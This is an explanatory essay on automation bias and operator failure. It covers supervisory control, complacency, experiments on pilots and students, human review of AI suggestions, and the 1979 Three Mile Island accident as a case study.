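# Automation bias and operator failure in supervised automated systems

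## What a human supervisor is asked to do

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated system's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. Psychologists and engineers study it mostly in supervisory control, where a machine does the work and a person monitors it and can intervene. Nuclear power plants, airliners and air defence batteries run this way much of the time, and so does a car that steers itself while its driver watches the road. When such a system goes wrong, the supervisor may fail to stop it because they trusted the machine too much, but the demands of the job can also cause a supervisor who doesn't trust the machine at all to fail. Telling these cases apart requires a fairly exact understanding of the job.

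Supervisory control usually combines an automatic process, a display, an alarm and a person who can override the automation. In a chemical works, for example, a controller might read a thermometer in a heated tank and open or close a steam valve to hold the contents at 80°C. A screen in the control room shows the temperature, and an alarm sounds if it reaches 95°C. An operator sits within reach of a switch that disconnects the controller and lets a person work the valve by hand, but on most days the operator touches nothing.

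In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) give an even simpler example, an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. They trace the term "supervisory control" to the way a boss deals with staff. The boss gives general instructions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary. When a computer replaces the staff, the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer and cannot follow everything it does.

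One account describes the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening if necessary, and learning from the result. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* adds diagnosing the problem between monitoring and intervening. The person's share of this work varies from system to system. In the nuclear plants that one workshop discussed, electronics triggered the emergency systems when something went extremely wrong. Operators took the follow-up actions and handled less threatening failures entirely by themselves. Engineers left them that work partly because nobody could write down the equations and criteria needed to program a response to non-routine situations.

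### Approval and veto

Aviation researchers distinguish "management by consent", in which the supervisor must approve each action before the machine takes it, from "management by exception", in which the supervisor can only stop the machine. In the chemical works, a controller under management by consent would need the operator's approval before each change to the steam valve. Under management by exception, it would make the change, show it on the screen and carry on unless the operator objected.

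If the operator is distracted, a system that needs approval for each action stops, whereas one that gives the operator only a veto carries out every action. Requiring approval therefore protects better against inattention, at least where stopping is safe. However, it slows the process, and an operator who has approved a hundred sound requests may not read the next one very closely.

*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, and the reason pilots gave most often was control. Their preference moved toward management by exception, which leaves the pilot only a veto, when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not critical. Giving up approval is sensible enough for unimportant tasks, but it is more worrying when pilots are busy, because they then have the least attention to spare for using the veto. These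 were stated preferences, and pilots may behave differently in the cockpit. In the same survey, 78.2% of pilots said that automation had surprised them at some point.

### The four steps of an intervention

Suppose the steam valve sticks open and the tank begins to heat up. To prevent an accident, the operator has to complete four steps, each of which can fail in a different way.

1. Notice that something is wrong. The failure is a missed signal: the alarm is broken and nobody is looking at the screen.
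2. Understand what is wrong. The failure is a misdiagnosis: the operator sees 90°C and blames the thermometer.
3. Decide what to do. The failure is a wrong choice: the operator knows that the valve has stuck but lets the tank run on, hoping to save the batch.
4. Act in time. The failure is a botched or late action: the operator shuts the wrong valve, or shuts the right one after the tank has boiled over.

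Regulators use nearly the same list to estimate how often operators will fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) divides a human action into detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution, and adds coordination when several teams work together. Failure at any one of these can make the whole action fail.

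The method handles time separately from errors in the steps themselves. Pc covers those errors, and Pt is the probability that an operator needs more time than is available. The time needed and the time available both vary from one occasion to the next, so the analyst compares their distributions rather than single figures.

Suppose the tank takes ten minutes on average to boil over, and an operator takes six minutes on average to notice, diagnose, decide and shut off the steam. The average margin is then four minutes. If each time varies independently, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of two minutes, the margin has a standard deviation of about 2.8 minutes. It falls below zero in roughly 8% of cases, and the tank then boils over even though the operator has done everything correctly.

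### Names for what goes wrong

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. A *commission error* is following a wrong automated instruction despite available information that contradicts it. A spell-checker can cause both. Someone who sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it has made an omission error. Someone who accepts the spell-checker's wrong change to a client's surname, even though the client's signature is on the desk, has made a commission error. Without the signature, the mistake would be due to a lack of information.

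Real failures seldom have a single clear cause. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, give the example of the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. Those who relied on the system accepted its figures despite substantial evidence against them, and preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. Kahn and her co-authors see this as automation bias, but they also quote a researcher on the scandal who blames "the gross failure of management". Both explanations may be true, but they call for different remedies.

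*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its risk of failure warrants, usually after a long run of correct operation. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried the company's Autopilot driving system and wrote in an email, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot" that he drove past his exits while busy with messages and calls. Within weeks, as Kahn and colleagues recount, Autopilot failed to tell a white trailer from a bright sky, and the resulting crash killed a driver who had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Applying the definition requires a judgement about how much checking was enough, and after a crash people tend to judge that the operator should have checked more.

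Complacency and automation bias are hard to separate in practice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats them as overlapping effects of where people direct their attention, and reports that both occur in experts as well as novices.

*Disuse*, the opposite fault, is ignoring or switching off automation that is working correctly, as when a householder takes the battery out of a working smoke alarm because burnt toast has set it off too often. Distrust is one possible motive. Another is wanting to stay good at a job, which gives operators a reason to do it by hand. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discusses how much their own skill matters to people, and mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

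According to Sheridan and Hennessy, over-reliance and disuse both depend on how trustworthy the system seems to the operator, which may be far from how trustworthy it is. An operator who doubts a sound system wastes time checking its details, and past some point prefers to do the work alone. Operators can also rely on a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite research in which relatively inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer despite ready evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

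The last two terms have less to do with trust. A *mode error* is acting as if the automation were in one operating mode when it is in another. For example, a driver touches the brake, which puts the cruise control on standby, then forgets this and takes a foot off the accelerator, so the car slows down in fast traffic. The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the loss of awareness and skill that makes someone who passively monitors a system slow or unable to take over. Someone who follows spoken directions across an unfamiliar city and then loses the signal experiences a mild form of it.

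Operators can guard against many of these errors with a *cross-check*, which means comparing the automation's output with independent raw data. The operator in the chemical works might read a second thermometer on the side of the tank. This works only if there is a second thermometer and enough time to go and read it.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's five-page paper, which is mostly about process plants, centres on the out-of-the-loop problem. She argues from other people's studies and from reasoning about what automation does to a job, and reports no experiment of her own.

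Designers may regard human operators as unreliable and inefficient and want to eliminate them, although designers' own errors can also become a major source of operating trouble. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, which removes the easy parts of the work and leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not work out how to automate. Broadly, the operator must monitor the automation and take over or call for help when it fails.

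Taking over manual control requires practised skill. When experienced operators move a process from one level to another, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new value. With inexperienced operators, it swings back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. If the temperature swings after such an operator takes over the steam valve, they will struggle to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own poor corrections.

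Knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which a classroom cannot replace. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment they take over. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do so and has to act on very little information.

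A person usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so the plant needs unusual actions. The operator should then be more skilled than average and have a lighter workload, but automation has probably left the operator less skilled, and the emergency adds to the workload.

Bainbridge thought it nearly impossible for a person to monitor an automated process effectively. She cites Norman Mackworth's 1950 research on vigilance for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants therefore install alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can copy down figures without taking them in. The automation may also hide a growing fault, because a controller that compensates for the fault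 keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate.

Owners install computers because they decide faster than people and take more factors into account. The operator can't follow such decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how it can be good enough to approve them. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task". Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

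How widely the argument applies depends on what the override does. An elevator operator with a "door open" button needs almost no skill, nor does anyone who can safely stop a process with one switch. Bainbridge accepts this, and where shutdown is simple and cheap she would make it automatic. Her argument applies most strongly where someone must keep the process going through the emergency, as in her example of an aircraft in flight. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she rejects human backup and says the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process.

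Little of this concerns trust. Bainbridge does say that operators will not monitor a system well after it has run acceptably for a long time, which is complacency. But faded skills, limited knowledge of the plant's current state and decisions made too fast to follow would hamper even a supervisor who had distrusted the machine from the start.

### Four explanations for a failed intervention

So investigators of any accident need to ask whether people trusted the machine too much, distrusted it wrongly, lacked information, or lacked time. Each possibility requires different evidence.

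A failure counts as over-trust only if people had contrary information within reach, had time to look at it, and either did not look or explained it away. Wrongful distrust requires that the machine was right and that someone overrode or ignored it. To establish that people lacked information, an investigator has to reconstruct what the displays showed at the time and ask whether a careful search would have revealed the truth. Hindsight makes this harder, because everyone now knows which of several hundred readings mattered. To establish that people lacked time, the investigator compares the time they needed with the time they had, as in the example of the tank.

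More than one explanation can apply to the same accident. A crew with a misleading display may also be short of time, and may trust the display more readily as a result. Distinguishing the explanations still matters, because a remedy for one problem can be useless or harmful for another. Telling operators to be more sceptical may reduce over-trust, but it also makes them more likely to override a machine that is right. A second supervisor might catch a reading that the first one missed, but cannot help if no instrument displays the information.

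## Experiments on why people stop checking a reliable machine

Experimenters can make sure in advance that people have access to information that contradicts the machine and time to look at it, whereas accident investigators have to reconstruct these conditions afterward. Experimenters usually put a gauge that is always right on the same screen as a computer that is sometimes wrong, and count how often people follow the gauge.

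### Students with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, describes one experiment in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, her final report on a research project for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of 8 minutes 20 seconds. They mostly concentrated on using a joystick to keep a symbol of their aircraft lined up with a drifting circle. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and another whenever a gauge moved into its red zone. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds in the red, so a student who had not responded by then had missed the event. The eight flights contained 100 events in all.

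Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka's team warned them that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid missed six of the 100 events, and on another six it gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map. The other students had no aid and watched the instruments.

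| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" is what remains of the unaided students' total after subtracting the rows above it.

Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while unaided students missed 0.18. Both groups had the same events and instruments, so the aid must have caused the difference. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

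Skitka's discussion wrongly gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%. They missed an average of 2.44 out of six, which means an accuracy of 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an article on the 1999 journal version by Skitka and her colleagues, gives miss rates of 41% with the aid and 3% without, which match the averages. The overall score of 88.67 also adds up only if the average of 2.44 is right. The 65% is probably the commission error rate, since 3.92 out of six is 65%.

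The aid still helped overall. Students using it gave about eleven more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the other twelve, a net gain of five. But that total treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a mistake on one of those twelve events had done more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without the aid. In a power plant or an aircraft, the harm from a rare fault that the automation mishandles could easily far exceed that ratio.

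On average, the aided students underestimated how reliable their computer was. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, but it actually announced 94%. They did not spend the attention they saved on steering, since they tracked the circle no better than the unaided students did, and they rated the task just as difficult.

Students' beliefs about the aid's purpose mattered more. Those who agreed that it made their responses more accurate, or that it relieved them of responsibility for watching the instruments, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. Skitka's table also shows that students who reported more failures by the aid made fewer errors. The table labels the measure as the percentage of events on which students thought the aid had failed, and its correlations with errors are negative. Yet Skitka concludes, with some puzzlement, that the students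 who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. Students may have checked more because they distrusted the aid, or they may have noticed more failures because they checked.

### Professional pilots

Students working for course credit have little at stake and no training to fall back on. Kathleen Mosier worked with Skitka on the student experiments. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues studied the same question with pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits, who flew simulated flights that included planned automation failures.

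In one trial, the cockpit's alert display showed a false warning of an engine fire. While preparing for the flight, the pilots had been reminded that five other indicators of a fire were available. According to Aviation Today, nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

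Mosier and colleagues also found that the pilots, when explaining their decisions, were likely to "remember" seeing cues they would have expected but that had not been present. An investigator who asks a crew whether they checked the other instruments may therefore get an honest but false answer, so recordings of what people looked at are much better evidence.

The experimenters also tried making some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked more and made fewer errors. The experimenters made that comparison after the fact, and conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

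Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt, as well as over-trust, could explain the pilots' behaviour. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that the computer has noticed something he missed, which is closer to the out-of-the-loop problem than to faith in the machine. The format of the automation also seems to matter. In a separate simulator study mentioned in the article, 25% of pilots using paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the engine's condition automatically.

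### Failing to look, or looking and disbelieving

An operator can follow a computer's wrong instruction without checking the gauge that contradicts it, after reading the gauge and deciding that the computer is more likely to be right, or after looking at the gauge without taking it in. Making the gauge more prominent could help with the first problem, but it would do little for someone who has read the gauge and dismissed it. The difference also affects how much we blame people, because not looking is careless, whereas someone who sees the evidence and still obeys has let the computer's instruction replace their own judgement.

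Skitka tried to separate these possibilities with three written scenarios in which participants did not have to look for any information. In the first, 70 students imagined themselves as pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer indicates that engine 1 is on fire, while the gauges show engine 1 normal and engine 2 failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges (50%, 80% or 90% for each) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

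She scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so students showed no general preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. The average was −0.01 in a second scenario, about a car that might be overheating, and 0.04 in a third, about a nuclear reactor.

Skitka infers that people in the flight experiments made commission errors because they did not check the gauges, not because they read and discounted them. The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The scenarios told students exactly how reliable each source was, which real operators rarely know, and gave them unlimited time to decide. The average of zero also hides differences between people. In the aeroplane scenario, students clustered on either side of zero, some leaning toward the computer and others toward the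 gauges.

Students showed a different bias in the car and reactor scenarios, where one source indicated that action was needed and the other implied that nothing was wrong. They tended to side with the source that indicated action. In the reactor scenario, they followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown, and the gauges in about 69% when the gauges indicated one. The preference for action was strongest when failing to shut down could have released radioactivity. In the car scenario, it disappeared when stopping meant pulling over in an unsafe part of town.

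This complicates the earlier results, because the aid's wrong instructions in the flight experiments were generally to do something, while the gauges implied doing nothing or something else. The false fire alarm followed the same pattern. Some of what looks like deference to a computer may therefore be a preference for acting when there might be danger, and people might have done the same if a colleague had shouted "fire". That preference can't explain omission errors, though, where the students did nothing because the computer didn't prompt them.

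### Where the attention goes

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) examined what people look at when they stop checking a machine. Forty people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand, while automation monitored the engine systems for malfunctions and missed some of them. The share of malfunctions it caught stayed the same for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

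After about twenty minutes, people whose automation performed consistently were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed, while people whose automation performed unevenly kept watching. In another version of the experiment, monitoring the engine systems was the only task, and people detected the failures very efficiently with either kind of automation.

This second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop checking a reliable machine simply because they come to trust it. When people had nothing else to do, they caught the automation's failures, even though it was just as reliable. They seem to have neglected the automated task because other tasks needed their attention more. However, the sessions lasted only thirty minutes, so the finding does not contradict the vigilance research Bainbridge cited, in which people could not stay attentive to a quiet display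 for more than about half an hour.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later built a general account around attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, they conclude that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. In their model, both complacency and automation bias arise from the interaction of the person, the situation and the machine. Even a diligent operator with three tasks and attention for two will neglect the one that seems to need no help, and will have no reason to start checking it again if nothing goes wrong.

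The account also helps explain why the students relied on an aid they underrated. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from dependence, a behavior, and reports that the correlation between them is often low. People use automation they distrust if they are too busy to do without it or their employer insists. A questionnaire about trust therefore predicts poorly whether someone will check.

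How much people stop checking also depends on how much the machine does for them, which researchers call the *degree of automation*. At the low end, a system filters information or highlights a warning. Higher up, it diagnoses the problem, then recommends a response, and at the top it carries out the response by itself. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that as the degree rises, performance improves and workload falls while the automation works, but people know less about what is going on and do worse when it fails. Wickens describes this pattern as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls" and calls it the lumberjack analogy.

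In the published meta-analysis, outcomes worsen roughly when the system moves from analysing information to choosing the action. An operator who receives only a diagnosis still has to decide what to do, and will probably look at the process to do so, while one who receives an instruction can just carry it out. Skitka's aid told students which action to take, so it was the riskier kind.

### When skipping a check is sensible

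Nobody can check everything, and a check that takes attention away from something else has a cost. Suppose that a machine is right with probability *r*, that an uncaught error causes a loss *L*, and that one check costs *c*. If the check always reveals the error in time to prevent the loss, then it pays when

(1 − *r*) × *L* > *c*.

The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents. If checks reveal only half of the errors, it shrinks by half.

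The operator of the steam-heated tank can walk over to a second thermometer once per batch. If the main thermometer is wrong for one batch in 1,000 and a spoiled batch costs £20,000, this check prevents an average loss of 0.001 × £20,000 = £20 per batch. If the walk takes £5 worth of the operator's time, the check is well worth making.

Then the owners install a better thermometer, which is wrong for one batch in 10,000. Each check still costs £5 but now prevents an average loss of only £2. Over 10,000 batches, the operator would spend £50,000 worth of time to save one batch worth £20,000. A sensible operator stops checking, and so misses every failure of the main thermometer. Someone looking only at the record of misses would conclude that the operator had grown complacent.

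If a boil-over can injure people and the loss is £5 million, each check saves an average of £500, so the operator should check even with the better thermometer. This is why skipping checks is reasonable with a spell-checker but dangerous at a reactor, even if the two machines are equally reliable.

Two things can lead a real operator to the wrong answer. First, the person who makes the effort to check may not be the person who suffers the loss. The operator has to walk to make the check, while the company and the neighbours would suffer most of the harm from an explosion. Second, the operator has to estimate *r* from experience, and experience of a reliable machine includes hardly any failures. Wickens calls such failures black swans, and gives the example of a fault that occurs 0.1% of the time across all users but never for the typical individual. If a machine fails once in 1,000 uses on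 average, someone who has used it 200 times has an 82% chance of never having seen it fail, and so could easily conclude that it never does.

The same reasoning applies to Skitka's experiment. A gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds, so a student who wanted to be certain of seeing every gauge event had to look about every ten seconds, or some 400 times over the eight flights. Four of the six unannounced events were on the gauges, so an aided student who looked that often would have found an unannounced event on about one look in a hundred. An unaided student, who had to find every gauge event personally, would have found one on about one look in five, and so had far better reason to keep looking. Skitka did not tell the students how to weigh missed gauge events against bad steering, so the aided students may have struck a reasonable balance between the two.

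Their commission errors are harder to defend this way. An instruction from the aid also showed the student when and where to look, and the student could check it by glancing at another part of the same screen.

### Is "complacency" an explanation?

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machinery, argued in *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003) that a missed signal does not prove complacency. An operator with several instruments to watch has to divide attention between them, and even the best possible division will miss some signals. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal operator would look at each instrument, and then find that the real operator looked less often. Moray called looking too often scepticism, and looking about as often as the ideal operator "eutactic" behaviour.

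Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a broader criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), arguing that words such as "complacency" replace one label with another. An investigator finds that a crew missed a fault, concludes that the crew was complacent, and cites the missed fault as evidence. This account doesn't describe what was going on in the crew's minds, and no observation could disprove it. The word can also apply to almost any accident in which somebody missed something.

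The charge is fair against many accident reports but weaker against the experiments, because researchers can measure checking separately from its results. Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens defended related ideas, including trust in automation and mental workload, in a 2008 reply. They argued that each can be measured by behaviour, physiology or questionnaires, that each is distinct from performance, and that experiments have disproved some claims about them.

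The best evidence on complacency itself comes from Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008). They had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and compared the readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis with the readings needed to verify it. People checked too little even while the aid was right, so the measure did not depend on a bad outcome. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, commission errors were associated with the lowest levels of checking, though not everyone who checked too little made the error. People who had met deliberate failures in training checked more.

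This removes the circularity, because checking behaviour could have turned out to be unrelated to errors. It only partly answers Moray, because Bahner and her colleagues compared people with someone who verifies every diagnosis completely, and complete verification may itself waste effort when the aid is very reliable. Calling the shortfall complacency still requires a judgement that more checking would have been worth the effort, though that judgement is often easy to make in a dangerous plant.

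### Reviewing the output of AI systems

Most of these experiments used simple aids that monitored gauges. People now review the output of AI systems, whose errors can be less obvious, and two recent experiments suggest that many of the earlier findings still apply.

*Bias in the Loop* (Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues, 2025), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants. They reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task (attaching labels or values to data). Some had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. In the formula, *c* must therefore include the work that follows finding an error as well as the effort of looking for one. An organisation that requires a long form for each objection can expect its reviewers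 to object less often.

Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, while those who viewed it favourably relied on it too much. The experimenters measured these attitudes but did not assign them, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways, and making people more sceptical might not make them more accurate.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with an AI system's predictions. They worked under a time limit on half of the images in each round.

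The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but about 7% of the time an expert who had been right alone went wrong after seeing inaccurate advice. Earlier studies in other branches of medicine found rates of 6% to 11%. No group did the second round without AI, so some of the overall improvement might be due to practice. A few of the reversals might also have happened anyway, since experts rarely give exactly the same estimate twice.

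Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent, but it made them worse, with final answers further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues connect this with *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a number that one has already seen. A common way to measure the pull of advice is to divide how far a person moved by how far away the advice was:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

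An expert who first estimated 30%, saw an AI prediction of 50% and settled on 40% would have given the prediction a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, the researchers found that the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did, and more when time was short.

A weight near one half is reasonable if an adviser is about as accurate as you are and makes independent mistakes, because averaging the two estimates is then roughly the best you can do. People usually move only about 30% of the way toward advice. But if an expert gives every prediction the same weight, a bad one will influence them as much as a good one. To do better, the expert has to recognise which predictions are bad, and with tumour cells there is no infallible gauge on the same screen. Checking a prediction means making the estimate again by eye, which is the work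 the AI was supposed to reduce.

Experts who had more professional experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less, but those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence in an AI-assisted answer may therefore reflect the AI's presence as much as any checking the reviewer did.

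## Three Mile Island, 1979: operators who overrode a working safety system

The students and pilots in the experiments went wrong by doing what a computer told them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators went wrong by turning down automatic equipment that was doing its job. Part of the plant's second reactor melted on 28 March 1979. It was the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power, although according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* its small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on health. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors and their operators.)

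### How the plant was cooled

Pumps pushed water through the reactor's core, where the nuclear fuel heated it, and on to the steam generators. There it heated a separate supply of water, the feedwater, which boiled into steam that drove a turbine. The water in the reactor's own loop was far above its normal boiling point, and only high pressure kept it liquid. If the pressure fell far enough, the water would boil in the core.

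A tank called the pressuriser controlled the pressure in the loop. It held water with a cushion of steam on top. When the pressure rose too high, a relief valve above the tank opened and let steam out through a drain pipe. If that valve failed to close, operators could shut a block valve in the same line. If the loop lost too much water, high pressure injection pumps started automatically and added more.

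After a reactor shuts down, radioactive decay in the fuel still produces heat, at first about 6% as much as the running reactor did, so the core has to stay under water.

No instrument at Three Mile Island showed whether water covered the core. According to the NRC, the staff assumed that it did if there was enough water in the pressuriser. This works as long as the only steam in the loop is the cushion at the top of the pressuriser. Once water boils in the core, the steam pushes liquid out of the reactor and up into the pressuriser, so the gauge rises while the core dries out.

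### From 4:00 to 6:22 in the morning

The feedwater pumps stopped 36 seconds after 4 a.m. The water in the reactor loop heated up and expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down. So far everything had worked as designed. The pressure then fell. The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open.

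A light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the crew assumed that the valve had shut. The light showed the valve's *commanded state* (what the control system had ordered), but the crew read it as the *actual state*. A car would have the same flaw if its "doors locked" light came on whenever the driver pressed the lock button, even if a bolt had jammed.

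Two minutes into the accident, the pressure had dropped so far that the injection pumps started, adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, let them run for about two and a half minutes, then switched one off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. About a minute later, steam bubbles began to form in the loop. The pressuriser gauge kept rising, and the crew began draining water through another pipe.

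In the first 100 minutes the loop lost some 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity, through the stuck valve and that pipe. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute. At full flow the injection pumps supplied about three times that much, but after Frederick's change they supplied less than a third of it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that if the operators had left the pumps on, the plant's owner would have suffered little more than an inconvenience.

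Shortly after 5:00, the four main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The crew feared damage, so they switched two off at 5:14 and the other two 27 minutes later, which ended the forced flow through the core. At 6:22 they shut the block valve, 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. That stopped the leak, but nobody turned the injection pumps back up for almost another hour. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water.

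### Why the crew thought there was too much water

Instructors had taught the operators never to let the pressuriser fill completely, which they called "going solid". Without a steam cushion, the pressure is hard to control and the system may be damaged. Frederick told the commission that the fast-rising level "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive".

The level rose at first because the crew had turned on a pump that added water faster than the valve was losing it, and then because the steam generators boiled dry, which made the remaining water heat up and expand. For the first minute or two, it was therefore reasonable to think the system was filling up. Once the remaining water began to boil, that idea was badly wrong, but the gauge reading kept rising.

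The steam generators had boiled dry because two valves on the emergency feedwater lines were shut. Two panel lights showed this, but a maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. A crew member found the problem after eight minutes. The crew was already struggling with about 100 alarms, and Craig Faust, the other operator, said, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The commission judged that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome, except that it distracted the crew.

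The pressure gauge reading should have worried the operators more. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, said he had never seen a high level together with low pressure. The crew had not seen it either, in the plant or in simulator training. But the situation was not entirely new to the industry. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant had stuck open after a loss of feedwater, in an event that began almost identically. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, defends the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. He is not a neutral witness, because he had been in the same position, but his experience shows that the situation was foreseeable enough to train for.

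Other evidence of a leak kept arriving, and the crew explained it away or failed to see what it meant.

| Evidence | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|
| Drain pipe below the relief valve at up to 285°F | The valve always leaked a little, and the pipe was still cooling after the valve had opened |
| 4:11: alarm for high water in the sump of the containment building, which encloses the reactor | They did not know where the water came from, and later stopped the sump pumps in case it was radioactive |
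| 4:20: neutron count in the core above normal | They did not recognise it as a sign of steam |
| Around the same time: rising heat and pressure in the containment building | They turned on fans and cooling equipment |
| After 5:00: coolant pumps shaking | They switched the pumps off to protect them |

The temperature of the drain pipe was the best clue. One emergency procedure stated that 200°F indicated an open valve. But William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of 198°F and just over 200°F during normal running, because a valve had been leaking slightly. By letting the plant run with this leak, the owner had made the warning threshold almost useless. The 285°F reading during the accident was still well above anything Zewe remembered as normal, but he recalled seeing only about 230°F that day.

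### Trust in a light, distrust of the pumps

The crew's reliance on the valve light fits the test for over-trust fairly well, because they had two hours to look at the contrary information available to them and explained it away. Their mistake resembles an omission error, since the panel gave no alert that the valve had stuck.

The crew cut back the injection because they believed the plant didn't need the water, not because they particularly distrusted the pumps. This was disuse of automation. A crew more inclined to defer to automation would have left the pumps alone and saved the core, so more scepticism of machines could have helped only in reading the indicator light.

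Both errors came from a misdiagnosis. Once the operators believed that the loop was too full, they explained each new reading separately or not at all, and did not ask whether one leak could account for them all. The misdiagnosis lasted over two hours, too long to be explained by a lack of time. It lasted partly because the crew had no gauge for the water over the core and no direct sign of the valve's position.

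"Operator error" accurately describes what happened in the control room but does little to explain it. In *Human Factors in Large-Scale Technological Systems' Accidents*, Meshkati (1991) discusses Three Mile Island alongside the Bhopal chemical leak and the Chernobyl reactor accident, and argues that such errors often result from poor design, training and management. He cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's point that blaming operators is convenient, since blaming the design would mean expensive refits and blaming management would threaten the people in charge.

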